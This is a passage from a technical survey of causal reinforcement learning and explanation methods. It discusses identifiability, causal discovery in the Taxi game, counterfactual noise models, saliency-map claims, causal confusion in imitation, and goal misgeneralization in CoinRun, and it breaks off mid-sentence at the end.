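In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that also reports new experiments, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the next state $s'$ and score each feature by the average size of $\partial s'/\partial s_i$. The formula contains neither a policy nor a value estimate, so two agents that rely on different features would get the same scores from the same model and states. The scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did, and they conclude that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones. However, they compared their scores only with random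 ones, not with saliency maps or Shapley values, and a method that gave every feature the same score everywhere would have been even more stable.

A correct causal chain can still help someone check a value estimate, because it leads to the rewards the estimate is meant to predict. For the delivery robot with 2 units of charge, the chains give values of 8 for recharging and 4 for going out. If the network's estimates are also 8 and 4, the chains explain well what the estimates predict.

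Suppose the network has learned to estimate the value of going out as twice the lamp reading, and a brighter bulb raises that reading to 5. The chain still gives 4, but the network's estimate rises to 10, and the robot leaves with a nearly empty battery. An explanation based on the graph would be that the robot went out to deliver parcels, which is true of the task but misses the reason for the mistake. Comparing the two values reveals an error of 6 points, but tracing that error to the lamp requires an experiment on the network.

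## What data can and cannot identify

An experiment on the delivery robot's network can show that its value estimate depends on the lamp, but not whether the lamp affects deliveries in the world. A log of past trips may fit several answers to that second question equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, or a family of answers that differ in a known way. More data of the same kind will not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable, because the rival models predict those data equally well.

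### Several graphs for one log

Take the rain $W$, soil moisture $X$ and display $D$ from the irrigation example, but give the display a small random error. In a long log all three are correlated, and rain tells us nothing more about the display once we know the soil moisture. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

| Graph | What changes if somebody pours water on the soil |
|---|---|
| $W \to X \to D$ | The display |
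| $W \leftarrow X \to D$ | The rain and the display |
| $W \leftarrow X \leftarrow D$ | The rain |

Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. The log rules out $W \to X \leftarrow D$, under which rain and the display would be uncorrelated, but it cannot distinguish among the three graphs in the table without further assumptions. Pouring water on the soil once or twice would show which of the three is correct. Knowing that rain falls before the sensor reads the soil would also be enough, since only the top graph has an arrow from rain to soil.

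If the display copies the soil exactly, as it did in the original example, the log also fits $W \to D \to X$, in which rain changes the display and the display wets the soil. Time order doesn't exclude this graph if both readings arrive together. To test this graph, someone has to change the display by hand and check whether the soil changes too.

Some algorithms avoid experiments by making assumptions about the noise. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) infers the direction of an arrow from the shape of the prediction errors. Suppose that soil moisture is the sum of rain and all other influences combined, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Predicting soil moisture from rain leaves an error of +1 or −1, whatever the rain was. The best linear prediction of rain from soil moisture is half the soil moisture. Its error is zero when soil moisture is 2 or −2,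 and +1 or −1 when soil moisture is 0. Because this error depends on soil moisture, rain can't be a multiple of soil moisture plus independent noise, so the arrow must run from rain to soil moisture.

LiNGAM cannot determine the direction of causation when the noise is normally distributed, because both directions fit the data equally well. It also requires linear relations, no loops and no hidden common causes, but it draws causal arrows even when these conditions don't hold.

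### The Taxi game

*A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information* (2023) reports clearly wrong results from causal discovery in the Taxi game, where a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger and drop them at their destination. The researchers recorded the states, actions and rewards of an agent trained with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and ran several discovery algorithms on the data. When LiNGAM was given the variables of a single time step, it produced a graph with arrows from the reward to the passenger's position and to the action. A version for time series found more sensible relations among the state features, but its graph still showed the reward causing the action.

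The action and the reward really are associated, and the mistake is only in the direction. The game gives its large reward only for a correct drop-off, so anyone who sees that reward knows which action the agent took. The paper describes LiNGAM as needing no further assumptions, but Taxi violates at least one of the assumptions LiNGAM already makes. The passenger's position is a label such as "south-west", which a linear equation can use only as an arbitrary number.

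The researchers chose a different algorithm, NOTEARS, for their final graph. It gives every possible arrow a weight, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the weights, forbids loops, and then deletes weak arrows. Squared error depends on the units of measurement, so the choice of units can affect an arrow's direction. Suppose soil moisture is rain plus independent noise, each with a variance of 1, and ignore the penalty. With the arrow from rain to soil, the unexplained variance is 1 for rain and 1 for soil, or 2 in total. With the reverse arrow, it is 2 for soil and 0.5 for rain, or 2.5 in total, so NOTEARS gets the direction right. But if the soil sensor used units twice as large, its readings would halve. The totals would then be 1.25 for the correct arrow and 1 for the reverse, so NOTEARS would choose the wrong direction.

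To get a realistic graph, the researchers constrained it using what they already knew. No later feature could influence an earlier one, relations had to be the same at every step, every current feature had an arrow to the action, and the action had an arrow to every feature at the next step. They judged the resulting graph to be the closest to the truth, but the constraints guarantee much of that resemblance. The constraints also add an arrow from the action to the destination, even though no action in Taxi changes the destination.

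Time order alone would not have corrected the causal direction between action and reward, because both are recorded in the same row of the data. Correcting it requires either knowing that the game computes the reward from the action or running an experiment. If the reward caused the action, making the agent act at random would remove the relationship between them. In Taxi the relationship remains, because random drop-offs at the right place still earn the large reward.

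### Actions that the log never shows

Random actions also fill gaps in a log. Suppose every robot in the log had either 2 or 5 units of charge, and followed a fixed policy of recharging at 2 and going out at 5. The log would contain no trips that started with 2 units. Going out might earn 10 points at any charge, 2 points per unit of charge, or nothing on a low battery, and all three rules fit every recorded trip. Going out with 2 units would be worth 10, 4 or 0 points under these rules, respectively, while recharging first is worth 8, so the policy is a mistake if the first rule is true.

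Occasional random trips would provide the answer, but some would end with a flat battery. Assuming a formula, such as 2 points per unit, avoids the need for those trips but gives wrong estimates if the formula is wrong. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) used a pessimistic assumption instead. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose doctors followed a good policy but took a random alternative 5% of the time. With at most 20 steps per patient, the doctors made at most roughly 1,000 random choices, which had to cover all the patients' states and the eight possible combinations of three treatments. For every pair of state and treatment missing from the log, they assumed that the patient would die, so the policy they learned never used a treatment that was untried in that state.

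This is a sensible precaution for choosing treatments, but it builds an assumption into the value estimates. If someone asked why the agent avoided a treatment, the explanation would be that the patient would have died, even though no patient in the log had received that treatment in that state.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The sepsis experiment also shows the effect of hidden variables. The simulated patients had four vital signs, and some had diabetes. Patients could be discharged once all four signs were normal and treatment had stopped. The doctors' policy used all this information, but Oberst and Sontag hid glucose and diabetes from the learner. Glucose problems were fairly rare, so in the learned model, stopping treatment usually led to discharge when the three visible signs were normal. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors' policy on two standard methods of evaluating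 a policy from logs, but did worse than the doctors' policy when Oberst and Sontag simulated new patients.

Confounding can make such errors larger, as in the earlier examples of the clinic and the shop. If doctors stop treatment only for patients whose glucose is normal, stopping looks safer in the log than it would be for all patients.

Hidden causes also create false arrows. Suppose low glucose leads to extra visits from nurses and raises the risk of death, and the log includes the visits but not the glucose. Visits then predict death even among patients with the same visible signs. An algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes has to connect the two, and it draws the arrow from visits to death because the visits come first. Lowering the value estimate after an extra visit would be correct, but explaining the drop by saying that visits harm patients would be wrong. Randomising the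 agent's treatments doesn't prevent this error, because the agent doesn't control the nurses' visits. Identifying the effect of the visits requires measuring glucose, varying the visits, or assuming that no such hidden cause exists.

Oberst and Sontag found a fault in their learned policy by simulating what would have happened to each recorded patient under it. About 10% of the patients died under their doctors' treatment but, according to the model, would have lived under the policy. One such patient's chart showed dangerously low glucose at several moments when the policy would have stopped treatment. The model's prediction was wrong, but it was useful because it identified a patient whose records somebody could check.

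### One coin or its reverse

Answering a question about one recorded patient or trip requires more than the correct causal graph. Bareinboim and colleagues associate explanation with the counterfactual level of the causal hierarchy, and give the example of asking whether braking hard prevented an accident. The answer depends on how random events would have turned out after a different action.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a north road or a south road, and each gets it to the customer on half of all days. In one town, a coin toss decides whether a storm closes both roads or neither. In a second, a coin toss decides which road a street market blocks. In a third, independent coin tosses decide whether each road is open. If the robot took the north road today and delivered its parcel, the probability that it would have succeeded on the south road is 1 in the first town, 0 in the second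 and 1/2 in the third. Experiments on single trips cannot identify this probability, because each trip uses only one road and both roads have a 50% success rate in every town.

The value estimates don't depend on the town either. If a delivery pays 1 point, each road is worth 0.5. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that, averaged over all recorded episodes, the counterfactual rewards of a new policy equal its ordinary expected reward under any compatible causal model. Suppose 100 days on the north road produced 50 deliveries. In the storm town, switching to the south road would change no day's result. In the market town, it would reverse every result, but the total would still be 50. An explanation can therefore include the south road's value without a model of the noise, but identifying which deliveries that road would have saved requires one.

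Somebody could look at the south road or send a second robot along it. Either would record what caused the blockage, so that cause would no longer be noise. This is rarely possible in medicine, because a patient can't receive two different treatments at the same time.

When both success rates are high, they narrow the answer without further assumptions. If the north road works on 90% of days and the south road on 80%, there must be between 70% and 80% of days on which both work. After a successful trip on the north road, the probability that the south road would have worked is between 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

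### What the usual noise models assume

The additive noise assumption, which the importance scores on a known graph also rely on, implies that the difference between the actual and expected outcome would be the same for the other action. The robot made 1 delivery on the north road, 0.5 more than expected. Adding this 0.5 to the 0.5 deliveries expected on the south road gives 1, the same result as in the storm town. But if the south road worked on 80% of days, the total would be 1.3 deliveries, which is impossible with a single parcel. Additive noise is better suited to quantities that can vary continuously.

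For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual assumption is monotonicity, which means that the action with the better average never does worse than the other on any occasion. Suppose the north road works on 50% of days and the south road on 80%. Monotonicity implies that the south road works on every day that the north road does, and on 60% of the days that it doesn't. Under this assumption, the two averages determine how often one action would work given the result of the other, but a market that sometimes blocks only the south road would violate it.

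With more than two outcomes, even the order in which a program lists them can change what it says would have happened under another action. In Oberst and Sontag's example, action $a$ leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and action $a'$ leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the program lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the outcome whose interval contains it. If the agent took $a$ and got outcome 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under $a'$, that interval belongs to outcome 3 if the outcomes are in numerical order, but to outcome 4 if 4 is listed before 3.

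The answer "outcome 3" is odd, because $a'$ makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude it with a condition called counterfactual stability. If $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the probabilities of outcome $j$ under the two actions, then the outcome may change from $i$ to $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Here the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so outcome 2 could have changed only to outcome 4. Stability alone doesn't give the probability of that change. For this they use the Gumbel-max model, in which each possible outcome gets a random bonus and the highest total wins:

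$$Y = \arg\max_j\,\big(\log p_j + g_j\big), \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws bonuses that are consistent with the recorded outcome, replaces $p$ with $p'$, and finds the new winner.

| Noise model | Outcome 2 again | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
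| Number line, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |

The Gumbel-max model can reproduce any set of transition probabilities, so researchers can add it to a learned model after training. This also means that transition data cannot refute it. If two roads are equally likely to lead to a delivery, the model's stability property requires the outcome to be the same on both. The model therefore implies that a robot that delivered by one road would certainly have delivered by the south road too, which is false in the market town.

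### Bounds over all compatible models

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of answers over many noise models instead of picking one. In its construction, each possible value of the noise specifies the next state for every state-action pair. With three states and two actions there are $3^6 = 729$ possible values, and with ten states and four actions there are $10^{40}$. Searching over their probabilities directly is infeasible for problems of realistic size, so Lally and colleagues derived formulas that give the bounds without this search.

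Their small example shows that the precision comes from the added assumptions. From state 0 the process can move to state 0, 1 or 2, and in the recorded step it moved to state 1. The example asks where the process would have moved if it had been in state 1 instead, where it normally moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. With no added assumptions, each counterfactual probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Lally and colleagues object that state 2 was possible in the recorded step and didn't occur, which is no reason to think it more likely in the counterfactual one.

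They therefore add counterfactual monotonicity to the stability condition. Under the other action, the outcome that occurred must be at least as likely as it normally is after that action, and any outcome that could have occurred but didn't must be no more likely than normal. In the example, neither state 0 nor state 2 may exceed its normal probability, and the two probabilities must sum to 1, so they must equal their normal values of 0.4 and 0.6.

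The assumptions alone narrowed the range of 0 to 1 to a single number. They are plausible in many settings, but they do not hold for the market town, where success on one road makes success on the other less likely. Without them, the bounds are often too wide to use, and the uncertainty compounds over a long episode.

Estimating transition probabilities from a limited log adds another source of uncertainty. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval. Suppose we can infer from the log only that the north road works on 85% to 95% of days and the south road on 75% to 85%. If we assume nothing about the noise, the earlier range of 0.78 to 0.89 widens to between 0.71 and 1.

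The 2026 method searches for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have achieved a desired return under every model it allows. An explanation such as "a different dose at this step would have been enough" therefore does not depend on a single estimate of the probabilities or a single noise model, though it still depends on the assumptions of stability and monotonicity.

### Why pictures alone don't reveal their factors

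All these problems occur even when the variables are already named. An agent that learns from pictures must also find the variables, and there may be many ways to do so.

Suppose soil moisture $z_1$ and wind $z_2$ determine what a camera shows. They are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

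The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normal, with the same mean and variance. We can rewrite a network that draws the picture from soil and wind so that it draws it from $u$ and $v$ instead. It will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so we cannot tell from any collection of pictures which pair is the real one.

The problem also arises when the factors aren't normally distributed. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor mixes all the old ones. Training a network to make its factors independent is therefore not enough to recover the originals.

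The choice of coordinates changes the explanation of a value estimate. If the estimate is $V = 2z_1$, its gradient is 2 for soil and 0 for wind. In the other coordinates, $V = \sqrt 2\,u + \sqrt 2\,v$, and the gradient is about 1.41 for both factors. The first explanation has one relevant factor and the second has two equally relevant ones, although the estimate is the same for every picture. Choosing between them requires information beyond the pictures themselves, such as labels, pairs of pictures known to differ only in the soil, or restrictions on how the factors produce the picture.

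### Separating the relevant block

Rewards are a kind of label, and they can help to separate what matters from what doesn't. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, state conditions under which this works. Their subject is the reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They divide its internal representation into factors $z^c$ that cause the reward and spurious factors $z^{nc}$, such as the length of the answer. The data come from several environments, meaning sources or conditions with different distributions. The theorem assumes the following:

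- The representation $o = g(z^c, z^{nc})$ is invertible, so it loses no information about either group.
- The reward depends only on $z^c$ and noise, in the same way everywhere. Environments differ only in how the spurious factors arise.
- **Variability.** Any set of factor values that can't be defined by $z^c$ alone has different probabilities in at least two environments.
- **Invariance.** The learned factor $\tilde z^c$ has the same distribution in every environment.
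- **Minimal sufficiency.** $z^c$ contains all the information that helps to predict the reward and nothing else, and $\tilde z^c$ also contains all of that information.

If $\tilde z^c$ depended on a spurious factor, some range of its values would correspond to a set that $z^c$ alone can't define. By variability, the probability of that set would differ between two environments, which contradicts invariance. So $\tilde z^c$ is a function of $z^c$ only. If that function mapped two different values of $z^c$ to the same value, $\tilde z^c$ would be a coarser summary that still fully predicted the reward, and $z^c$ would not be minimal. The function must therefore be invertible.

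The learned factor contains the same information as the true one, possibly in different coordinates. This is called block identifiability, which means that the relevant factors can be separated from the irrelevant ones as a group, but not from each other. For example, if soil moisture and pests are both in the relevant group, a network could represent them equally well as their sum and their difference.

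The minimality condition can shrink the block further. Suppose the reward is twice the soil moisture $X$ minus the number of pests $P$, plus noise. The single number $2X - P$ predicts the reward as well as $X$ and $P$ together, so the minimal block is that number. The theorem would then recover only the expected reward, which doesn't help someone find out what the reward depends on. A block that had to predict the rewards of several actions, or of later steps, would usually contain more.

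Variability is a very strong condition. For example, if answer lengths range from 0 to 1, with all lengths equally common in one environment and frequency proportional to length in another, then lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 make up half of the answers in both. A learned factor that combined an answer's true quality with a flag for medium length would satisfy invariance and sufficiency but contain spurious information. The theorem excludes this pair of environments, but adding more environments doesn't solve the problem. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, when the spurious factor is continuous, any finite number of environments leaves some set of values, like the medium lengths here, that is equally common in all of them. Yang and colleagues' training includes a penalty on superfluous information, which would discourage the flag, but their proof doesn't use it.

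The training also differs from the theorem. It doesn't use environment labels, and its adversarial part removes information about the reward from $z^{nc}$, whereas the theorem requires that no spurious information enter $z^c$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causal mechanisms from observational preference data is still an open problem. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) notes that methods that look for features whose relation to the target is the same in every environment find causes only if interventions produced the differences between the environments.

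### Whether explanation needs more than control

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work that divided the hidden state into independent subsets and tried to identify each one. They argue that assuming independence is often unrealistic and that the division is unnecessary. If $f$ is invertible, an agent that receives $f(s)$ instead of the state $s$ can recover $s$ and choose the same action.

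Two constraints on a learned state are enough to separate it from noise, provided that each picture corresponds to only one combination of state and noise. The learned state must predict the reward, and the next learned state must depend only on the current one and the action, while the noise evolves separately. The result also requires that the true state has no redundancy, meaning that any two different states have different values under at least one policy. A learned state that satisfies the constraints leads to the same values as the true state under every policy. If one learned state stood for two true states, those two would therefore have equal values under every policy, which the no-redundancy assumption rules out.

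A picture often fits several states, and then the agent can only hold beliefs about the state. Suppose a camera measures a total brightness of 5, which is the lamp plus the sun's glare. The brighter the lamp is, the weaker the glare must be, so beliefs about them are linked even if the two are independent. Cao and colleagues therefore relax the constraint and allow the noise to be linked to the current state, as long as it doesn't help to predict the next state once the current one is known.

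An agent can even choose the best actions without some of the information in the state. Zhang and colleagues describe bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if every action brings the same expected reward and the same probabilities of reaching each class of equivalent states. A robot that washes dishes can ignore the kitchen's wallpaper, because changing it affects neither the rewards nor the dishes. Potential-based shaping similarly leaves the best policy unchanged, although it changes the Q-values.

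An explanation that names single factors needs more than this. Suppose a network represents the robot's charge $C$ and the traffic $T$ as $u = C + T$ and $v = C - T$. The robot should go out when it has at least 4 units of charge, which is the same as $u + v \geq 8$, so its decisions are as good as before. The value of going out, $2C$, is now $u + v$, and an attribution gives $u$ and $v$ equal credit. Raising $u$ by 1 with $v$ fixed means adding half a unit of charge and half a unit of traffic. A user who learns that $u$ matters can't tell that traffic is irrelevant.

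Merging states also discards information about earlier causes. If rain and a leaking pipe leave the soil equally wet, and the future is otherwise the same, bisimulation puts both situations in one class. The agent loses nothing, and it can still attribute a high estimate to wet soil. But a farmer deciding whether to call a plumber needs to know why the soil is wet, and the agent's state doesn't contain that information.

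Other explanations don't need the factors. The claim that wallpaper doesn't affect the estimate requires only the relevant block. The claim that one more unit of charge would raise the estimate by 2 doesn't depend on the coordinates. In these coordinates, adding the charge raises both $u$ and $v$ by 1, and their sum by 2. Any invertible representation of the same situations gives the same answer, because the estimate for each situation is the same. But getting that answer requires the situation after the change, so someone has to charge the battery or use a simulator that correctly predicts the effect of charging.

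## Testing an explanation by altering the environment

A video game can be such a simulator, because an experimenter can move an object in it and let the program draw the new screen. The agent's reaction then helps the experimenter check an explanation of its value estimate. Whether a feature causes reward in the environment is a separate question from whether the network uses that feature. Suppose the delivery robot's network still estimates the value of going out as charge plus lamp reading. The network also receives a traffic report and the colour of the robot's casing, but ignores both.

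| | The network uses it | The network ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes reward** | Charge: a fuller battery brings more parcels and a higher estimate | Traffic: a jam costs parcels, but the estimate stays the same |
| **Causes no reward** | Lamp: a brighter bulb raises the estimate, but a trip delivers no more parcels | Casing colour: new paint changes neither |

A faithful explanation of the estimate has to include the lamp as well as the charge.

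To find out whether a feature causes reward, an experimenter has to hold the agent's actions fixed. Otherwise, altering the feature could lower the agent's score only by changing what the agent does. For example, a very bright bulb could lead the robot to set out with a nearly empty battery and deliver less, even though the lamp has no effect on any given trip.

### Claims drawn from saliency maps

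Researchers have often explained agents without such a test. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, from 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence. In one of those three cases, researchers suspected that a MsPacman agent had memorised its routes. When they placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, the agent did not eat it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. The 46 claims include eight by Greydanus and colleagues, among them their reading of the Pong maps.

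Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on actor-critic agents, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could edit the game state. They drew gradient maps, blurring maps, and object maps, which they made by painting over one object at a time in the background colour.

In Breakout, the tunnel that the agent had opened through the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be salient too. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left, and more salient when they shifted them right. Shifting only the bricks is a weak test, because it also changes where the tunnel lies relative to the ball, and the tunnel might then matter less even to a perfect player. A better test was to mirror the bricks, ball and paddle together, which leaves the task the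 same except that left and right are swapped. The mirrored tunnel still didn't show the same saliency pattern.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the score remained about as salient as before.

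This result partly supports the maps. They marked the score, and the agent did depend on it, so the score belongs in the same cell of the table as the lamp. The scoreboard in Gopher may be another such case. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score or how much harm a given change would do. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four alterations. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Even these weak correlations may be partly artificial, because the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

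The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for any kind of map, but their appendix shows that with blurring maps, all five enemies were more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one enemy showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. That enemy also provided the most data, so the results for the other four may be too noisy to show an effect.

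Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and not an explanatory one. Their experiments support this for claims about concepts and strategies, such as aiming at tunnels, but don't show that the maps were wrong about the network. A map drawn for one frame can correctly show that the outputs are sensitive to the tunnel in that frame, but it doesn't establish that the agent would treat any tunnel in the same way. The evidence also comes from only two games and one training method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, argues that maps can become a systematic instrument if researchers track them over training.

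### Copying the brake light

An agent is most likely to use a feature that causes no reward if that feature accompanied the right action throughout training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem in networks that learn to copy an expert's recorded actions. In one example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It then does well on recordings of the expert but badly on the road, because the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

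De Haan and colleagues planted a similar cue in their experiments by adding the expert's previous action to the state in two control tasks and printing it as a small number on the screen in three Atari games. In Pong, the network with the cue predicted the expert's actions on new recordings better than the network without it, but earned less reward when it played. They also cite earlier driving results without a planted cue, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't. When driving, the network with past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

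Measures of association would not have shown that the cue was false. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the planted action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action. The two real causes shared 0.71 and 0.38 bits, so the false cue ranked above one of them. An attribution of the trained policy would probably have highlighted the cue, because the policy used it, although de Haan and colleagues didn't try this. Someone would still have had to recognise that using the cue was a mistake, which is easy when the cue is a number printed in the corner of a screen but hard when it is a car's past positions, which a good driver might well use.

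Their remedy was to train one network to act on any subset of the features. If $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that says which features are available, the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$

and training picks a new $G$ at random each time. The researchers then let the policies for different subsets act, and favoured the subsets that earned more. In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this singled out the true causes within tens of episodes. It depends on having the right variables, however. When they rotated MountainCar's coordinates so that every input mixed causes with the cue, the reward fell from −137 to −145. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a later approach, which uses records of where people look to train imitators to attend to the right things.

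### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

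They discovered this with an agent they had designed to be readable. The agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree chose actions based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

To test the explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Ordinary deep agents had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, where a human scores 14.6 and random play scores −20.7. With the opponent hidden, both the deep agents and the readable agents dropped to the level of random play. When the researchers retrained the readable agent without the opponent in its inputs, it scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent.

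Saliency maps of the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues take this as evidence against the maps, since they suggested that the agents were acting for the right reasons. But the maps did mark the opponent's paddle, which the agents were using. They didn't reveal the problem because a good player also has a reason to watch the opponent, which is to hit the ball past it. The two-by-two table doesn't reveal it either, because the opponent's position affects the reward and the network uses it. The network had learned the wrong relation, and a score for each object doesn't describe relations.

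### The coin and the wall in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

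*CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, so its small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive. More varied training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough.

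Langosco and colleagues also examined the value estimate separately from the policy. They compared the critic's average output at different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, over 950 images. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In terms of the table, the end of the level raises the estimate without causing reward, while the coin causes reward with no discernible effect on the estimate. The coin may still have mattered in some states, because an average can hide effects that cancel out.

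In another test, the agent could walk through the end wall. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there, but this agent kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. An explanation that attributed the value estimate to the wall would have been correct, but anyone who used it to predict the agent's behavior would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

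Langosco and colleagues drew gradient maps of the value estimate, which strongly marked the wall, and occasionally the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws. From these attributions, the researchers could tell that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but not whether the coin mattered at all. The maps gave a useful hint, but the researchers had to change the levels to settle the question.

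### Searching for harmful reliance

The Pong and CoinRun tests began with somebody's suspicion about a particular feature. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe a method that searches for such features in a trained agent:

1. Find the critical states, which are those with a higher value estimate than any state the agent can reach in one step. In practice, these are moments just before a large reward.
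2. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a different value. Keep only the results that are new to the agent, which with the settings used here means states that occurred at most once in its recorded runs.
3. Train a second policy that can act on different subsets of the features, as de Haan and colleagues did, but by Q-learning instead of imitation.
4. Run both policies for a few steps from each altered state. If the agent does much worse than the second policy does with some subset, report that the agent relies on a misleading correlation.

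Gajcin and Dusparic tested their method on a version of the Taxi game with an extra feature, a description of the passenger that usually indicated the destination. They trained a policy to rely on this description by scrambling the destination that the policy received. The method found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, one for each possible destination, all when dropping off the passenger. It didn't flag the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In a traffic game, the policy copied the car in front and ignored the traffic light. The method flagged the case in which the car in front drives through a red light. When they trained new policies on the features that the method had recommended for those situations, it flagged nothing.

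Unlike a single ranking of features, the advice is specific to particular situations. In the traffic game, the agent should ignore the other car at a red light but must watch it at a green one. However, the method detects reliance on a feature only when that reliance reduces reward within the next few steps. A policy that relies on the passenger's description without such a loss passes the test, although a faithful attribution would have to mention the description.

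Gajcin and Dusparic call the work exploratory. Both tests were easy because the researchers had planted the faults themselves and tried only four of the 32 possible subsets of features in Taxi and three of the 64 in the traffic game. The choice of critical states also depends on the agent's own value estimate. If that estimate is wrong, as in CoinRun, the method may search in the wrong places.

### Altered games and planted cues

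*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a benchmark built from alterations like those in Pong. HackAtari changes Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while they run, and it has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In one of Space Invaders, the shields move sideways by one to three pixels.

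The researchers tested agents from several training methods on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind of agent lost a substantial part of its score. The readable agents from the Pong study lost the least, about 20%. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a variation. They adapted far better than the agents. These results suggest that shortcuts are common, but the benchmark tests agents, not explanations of them.

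*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the idea of a planted cue to language models that learn by reinforcement when to use a tool, such as a program that runs code. The cue is a piece of text placed before the question, for example the header of a programming notebook. Each test question appears once with the cue and once without it, and the measure is

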